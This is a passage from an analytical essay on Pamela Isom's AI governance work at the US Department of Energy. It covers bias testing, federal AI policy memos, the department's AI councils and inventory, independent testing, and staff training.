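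Isom's argument is stronger for the input stage. In Europe, changing the model before any reviewer saw it removed the gender bias, but accuracy in the lending task fell from about 92% to 85%. The Danish data shows, however, that representation alone does not prevent bias. About 37% of the CVs in the database belonged to women and about 40% to men, with the rest unknown, and the AI still favoured men. Kaya and Bogers suspect that it learned from a period when recruiters could see names and photographs.

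Her checks throughout a system's life also look sensible, since they can reveal patterns that a single reviewer misses. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's summary of its experiment, recommends continuous monitoring and giving decision-makers data on their own possible biases. But such checks require information that an organisation may have good reasons not to collect. Jobindex stopped asking for candidates' gender in 2021 to keep recruiters from using it, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer many candidates' gender from their first names.

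### Fairness in federal policy since 2025

Isom's 2022 remarks on equity were in line with the administration she served. In March 2024 its Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to manage AI risks, "particularly those affecting the rights and safety of the public", in a memo reproduced by AGORA as *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The Trump administration replaced that memo in April 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, by OMB director Russell Vought (2025). The new memo put more weight on adoption but still required "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy". In a White House (2025) announcement explaining the change, the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for agencies' slow progress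 with AI.

The order on "woke AI" of 23 July 2025 was the sharper break. It requires the LLMs that agencies buy to follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and it describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that distorts AI. Its supporters could point to a real failure cited in the order, in which an image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings. A model that alters facts to improve representation is inaccurate, and Isom also wanted AI to be accurate.

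*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned the order into guidance that December. Vendors who want federal contracts must measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies. Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. Both are weaknesses whatever kind of bias an agency wants to find.

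The order rests on nearly the same premise as Isom's argument, that a model carries the values of the people who made it. Its supporters disagree with her about which values those should be. To them, an official who wants AI to be a "force multiplier for equity" is using public technology to promote a social agenda. Someone on Isom's side could answer that a model trained on past decisions already favours the people whom those decisions favoured, so leaving it alone isn't neutral. This answer is strongest where the past decisions were unfair, as with the biased loan officers. It is weaker in the solar example, where the model is accurate and the dispute is about how to spend a subsidy.

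The December guidance is in force in late 2026 and will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. It operates alongside Executive Order 13960 and the April 2025 memo, as Mondaq's *In bid to ban woke AI, White House imposes transparency requirements* explained. The guidance covers LLMs, so it doesn't apply to conventional models that score loans or plan grid upgrades. Agencies still have civil rights duties for those models and can still test whether a model fails one group more often than another, but the White House no longer supports equity as a goal.

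DOE's public account of its AI work has changed accordingly. The U.S. Department of Energy page on "Super Intelligence" does not mention fairness in its section on responsible use. The testing described there mainly addresses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and cyberattacks on the power grid. The page is a summary, so DOE may well still check its systems for bias. The page does include communities among the groups that DOE can help cope with the electricity demand of data centres.

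## Accountability, transparency and a trained workforce

If a DOE system treats people unfairly, someone has to find out, decide what to do and answer for the result. In April 2022 Isom told The Business of Government that her office's approach to governance involved "understanding our inventory", making decisions, and recommending how to get more from the department's investments in AI. She wanted senior officials to set the direction and people outside a project to test its systems.

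### Knowing what AI the department has

An agency can't test or switch off an AI system it doesn't know exists. The Department of Energy recorded its AI projects in a database called the AI Exchange. In the department's *FY21/22 Program Plan and FY23 Forecast* (2021), Isom's office listed improvements to the database among its achievements for 2021. The plan describes the database mainly as a way to match projects to the department's missions and decide where to invest. The inventory that Executive Order 13960 requires is also meant to let outsiders see how the government uses AI.

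The Department of Energy has reported an inventory of its AI uses every year since 2021, according to its October 2025 compliance plan. Each office enters its uses in an online application that checks for errors and sends the entries to managers for approval. Headquarters staff review the inventory before it goes to the White House Office of Management and Budget.

Isom said very little about transparency. The word does not appear in the published interview or in MeriTalk's reports of her talks in October 2021 and February 2022. Her office's plan uses it once, in a phrase about making AI technologies more reproducible and scalable, and the playbook lists the fewest risks under transparency of any principle. Edited interviews and short news reports can leave things out, and she did release the playbook to the public. But she did not explain in any of these texts how someone affected by a decision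 would learn that AI had contributed to it, or how they could challenge it. The accountability she described was mostly to senior officials.

### The AI Advancement Council

The 2021 plan proposed a council representing every part of DOE with a stake in AI. The AI Advancement Council of April 2022 was smaller and more senior. Deputy Secretary David Turk approved its charter, and OpenGov Asia listed five members. The under secretaries for science and innovation and for nuclear security were to co-chair the council. The other members were DOE's general counsel, its head of intelligence and counterintelligence, and the director of AITO, who served as executive secretariat.

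The council was to coordinate the department's AI work, set its priorities and advise AITO on strategy. Two under secretaries could commit large parts of DOE to a decision, which AITO could not do. But the council had no seat for the chief information officer or for anyone whose main job was privacy or civil rights.

Press reports of Isom's departure made two errors about the council. The two under secretaries were to co-chair it, but MeriTalk and the summary of FedScoop's article of 15 September 2022 said that Isom had led it. She had a seat and her team ran its administration, which can bring considerable influence because whoever prepares the papers affects what the members discuss. The council was a DOE body that set priorities for the department, although MeriTalk wrote that it would hold other federal agencies to account for their algorithms.

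FedScoop reported in April that the council's first meeting was planned for June. Isom left on 9 September, so she could have taken part for about three months at most. She later judged the council a success, but that is a short time on which to base the judgment.

For more practical work, her office convened a Responsible and Trustworthy AI Task Force with staff from across the department. She called the participation "fantastic" and said it had surprised her a little. The task force was to look at how to make independent test teams a permanent part of DOE. She also wanted to introduce everyday practices for running AI projects ethically.

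### Independent testing and certification

The test teams would carry out independent verification and validation, a practice that engineers already used for software whose failure would be dangerous or expensive. For example, DOE might order a model to predict which transformers on a power grid will fail, and specify that it must flag 90% of failures a week ahead. To verify the model, testers would check whether it reaches 90% on records that the developers have never seen. They would also validate it, because a model can meet its specification and still be useless. They would ask whether a week gives repair crews enough time, and whether the model raises so many false alarms that crews start ignoring them.

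The testers should come from outside the project because developers usually have a deadline and tend to test for problems they have already thought of. Isom made a similar point in *LeAnn Oliver and Pamela Isom*, a 2026 episode of her podcast AI or Not with Oliver, a former DOE colleague. "What we bank on is what we think will happen," she said. She would test cars meant for Hawaii in snow, even though nobody expects it there. Oliver preferred to test for Hawaiian weather first and do more testing before selling the cars in Alaska. Oliver's approach is more practical, since no team can test everything. But snow does fall on Hawaii's highest summits, and a tester who knew the islands would have thought of it, so the example supports Isom's case for outside testers better than it supports testing for every possibility.

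In April 2022 she also called for better test processes. AI needs them because a trained model, unlike a conventional program, has no written rules that a tester can check one by one. Testers have to choose a sample of cases and decide how many errors to accept, and they can get either choice wrong.

DOE probably did not have permanent test teams while Isom was there. In February 2022, MeriTalk reported that the department "has established" protocols against bias that included independent verification and validation teams. Two months later, Isom said the task force was "going to be looking at how we institutionalize" such teams. Perhaps some projects had outside testers, but the department had no standing arrangement.

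Her plan for tools to "audit and certify AI systems as responsible and trustworthy" is at least as hard to trace. DOE was still developing them in February and April. The playbook came out that August, but it helps teams find risks and doesn't certify systems. The 2025 compliance plan doesn't mention a certification tool or independent test teams.

Certification is difficult because it needs an agreed standard, and whether a system is trustworthy depends partly on its use. A model good enough to sort press cuttings may not be good enough to sort safety reports. A certificate can also go out of date when the model or its data changes. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024) reports that DOE's intelligence office had met one of the 13 requirements that the auditors examined in a 2022 law on AI in intelligence.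 For 11 others, the office depended on the Director of National Intelligence, who had yet to provide guidance on matters including the certification of AI systems.

DOE now aims for something narrower than a general certificate of trustworthiness. Its AI Governance Board is to encourage industry to form accreditation bodies that would write "Nuclear Quality standards for AI". This seems more achievable because the nuclear industry already has quality standards to build on.

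The Department of Energy now uses "validation and verification" in another sense. In its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy approved that December, the term means that users themselves check that the output is relevant and free of factual errors and hallucinations. These checks are worth doing, but they are not independent testing, because the person checking may be in a hurry to use the answer.

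After a freedom-of-information request, the ACLU (2025) published a text of OMB's April 2025 memo, possibly a draft. It comes closer to Isom's idea by requiring agencies to set up an independent review of "high-impact" uses before anyone accepts the risk. Isom, however, wanted reviewers to do more than read the project's own test results.

### Who may accept a risk

DOE has reorganised its AI governance several times since Isom left. In December 2023, on President Biden's instructions, it opened another office to coordinate AI research, according to E&E News' *DOE launches AI office*. The department's 2024 plan still included the AI Advancement Council, but by October 2025 the main forum was the AI Governance Board, chaired by the deputy secretary with the chief AI officer as vice-chair. The board includes the officials responsible for IT, cybersecurity, budget, privacy and civil rights,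 which fills the gaps in the earlier council. Outsiders, including the national laboratories, may advise the board but not take part in its decisions.

The board has to meet only once a year, so it can hardly review individual systems. The December 2025 policy leaves decisions about ordinary generative AI tools to lower-level officials, but the chief AI officer must approve every high-impact use, even if DOE has already approved the same tool for another use. From 2 April 2026, the department had to stop any existing high-impact use that didn't comply. The policy exempts research and national security systems.

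The law firm Covington (2025) summarised OMB's definition. AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, health, safety or critical infrastructure. Agencies that use such systems must, among other things:

- test them and plan for their risks before deployment
- assess their likely impact
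- monitor them in use
- provide adequate training and oversight
- offer timely human review

Most of this list resembles what Isom says in her talks, but that doesn't show she influenced it. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both the Biden and Trump memos to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. OMB describes the requirements as consistent with several laws and orders, including Executive Order 13960.

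Isom's council and her playbook differ in how far they centralise authority. The council gave decisions to some of the most senior people in the department, while the playbook helped project teams handle risks themselves. Oliver's work at DOE is a good argument for delegation. Her team automated the closing of accounts, which had taken accountants two hours each, and cut the time to six minutes. An accountant started each run, and someone could presumably correct a mistake afterwards, so requiring a deputy secretary to approve such a tool would waste their time.

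The case for central control is that officials who accept a risk for their own project get the benefit, while other people may suffer the harm. Twenty offices might each accept a small risk from the same vendor without anyone noticing that the department now depends on that vendor. DOE's division by stakes sensibly addresses both concerns, if someone sorts the uses correctly. System owners currently identify their own high-impact uses, and the compliance plan relies on "self-reporting". The chief information officer's staff will ask for a checklist when they review AI purchases. This should catch some mistakes, but not those made when a vendor adds AI to software DOE already owns.

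One entry in DOE's latest published inventory shows how little outsiders may learn from it. FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI* (2026) described a Dataminr tool that reports incidents around DOE sites, including those of the National Nuclear Security Administration. DOE has used it since January 2025 "in place of a large team". The inventory included nothing on how the department manages the tool's risks, and DOE did not respond to FedScoop's questions.

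DOE may still have taken precautions. Officials may have decided that the tool only informs the people who make the decisions, in which case it might not count as high-impact. But if it missed an incident near a nuclear weapons site, the consequences could be serious, and the public can't tell from the entry whether anyone has measured how often the tool misses incidents.

The chief AI officer's position is another weakness. When OMB issued its April 2025 memo, the White House said these officers should be "change agents and AI advocates", MeriTalk reported. At DOE the same officer approves high-impact uses, may waive OMB's requirements, and audits the waivers. Isom's office had a milder form of this conflict, since it both promoted AI and advised on its risks. An auditor from elsewhere would be better placed to object. Agencies must report waivers to OMB and disclose them publicly, according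 to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. The main checks on the officer therefore come from outside the department, through OMB and public disclosure, and Isom said little about the latter.

In the episode with Oliver, Isom said she wouldn't want AI to make certain decisions that "can't be undone". Her examples were medical interventions, shutting down the grid, and disconnecting a microgrid from the main network when the situation is uncertain. Whether a decision is reversible would be a useful question for DOE's checklist, though it can't settle every case. After a fault, a microgrid may have to disconnect in a fraction of a second, before any operator could react, so people would have to set the rules in advance and test them thoroughly.

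### What staff need to know

The more DOE delegates, the more it depends on the judgement of ordinary officials. In October 2021 Isom said that the workforce must understand "every aspect of AI-enabled technology", from its lifecycle to its risks and benefits, according to MeriTalk. Taken literally, that is too much to expect. Someone who uses AI to draft letters should know that it invents facts, but doesn't need to know where the processors came from. Isom's office had a more realistic plan, with training for leaders and for practitioners. The plan also covered the skills to buy AI responsibly, which matter because a buyer who can't question a vendor's test results has to take them on trust.

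In February 2022 she said that DOE was making sure its workforce was "educated and certified on AI ethics". MeriTalk's report doesn't include how many people were certified or what certification required. She was franker in April, when The Business of Government asked what had surprised her most about the job. She began by saying that she would like to see "more talent and capabilities in the department", particularly in responsible and trustworthy AI. The shortage also affected her test teams, because independent testers must be experts who aren't already working on the project.

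DOE has since tried to recruit and train more people. With the National Science Foundation, it launched a pilot programme to train 500 new researchers by 2025, and its personnel office has begun tracking AI posts and vacancies. The Department of Energy's (2025) strategy adds practical training with the department's own AI productivity tool. Researchers who can build a model and staff who can use one may still not know how to judge whether it suits a particular decision.

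The December 2025 policy comes closer to what Isom had in mind. It gave the department six months to set requirements for training that everyone who uses generative AI there must take. The subjects include ethical use, security, hallucinations, and "mitigating bias and discrimination", so DOE's training rules cover fairness, which its public page on responsible AI leaves out.

Training of this kind may not change much if it consists of warnings, which did little good in the European hiring and lending experiment. Isom later made a more promising suggestion when she told Oliver that governance should include "deep education or heightened education or literacy on trade-offs", and proposed that company boards spend a day working through the consequences of their AI. Officials learn more from practice in deciding when to overrule a model than from only hearing that models make mistakes.

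She also thinks training has to continue. In AI or Not's *Pupak Mohebali and Pamela Isom*, she said that AI literacy is "never enough", because the technology keeps changing and some people will always need the basic course that others took years ago. Mohebali, an AI policy consultant, argued that most organisations already have frameworks but struggle to put them into practice. Isom agreed, and said she hears from people that policy "sits on a shelf" and governance "just gets in the way". She blames long, complicated policies, and would explain to staff why the rules matter to them. That should help where people have misunderstood a rule, but the agency needs to change any rule that really does waste their time.

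Isom raised the claim that AI governance doesn't pay and answered "we can't afford not to", but she offered no figures. Oliver argued more fully that an organisation saves money by skipping governance only until it has to pay for a failure it could have foreseen. This is plausible but difficult to prove to a budget office, because nobody sees the failures that good governance prevented.

Isom tells her students that governance is a good skill to build because it is "not going to be replaceable by AI". Some of the work can already be automated, and she welcomed tools that can parse a long policy. An agency will still need a person to answer for its decisions, though perhaps fewer people to prepare them. According to the American Security Project, Isom teaches AI governance, so she has a stake in this advice.
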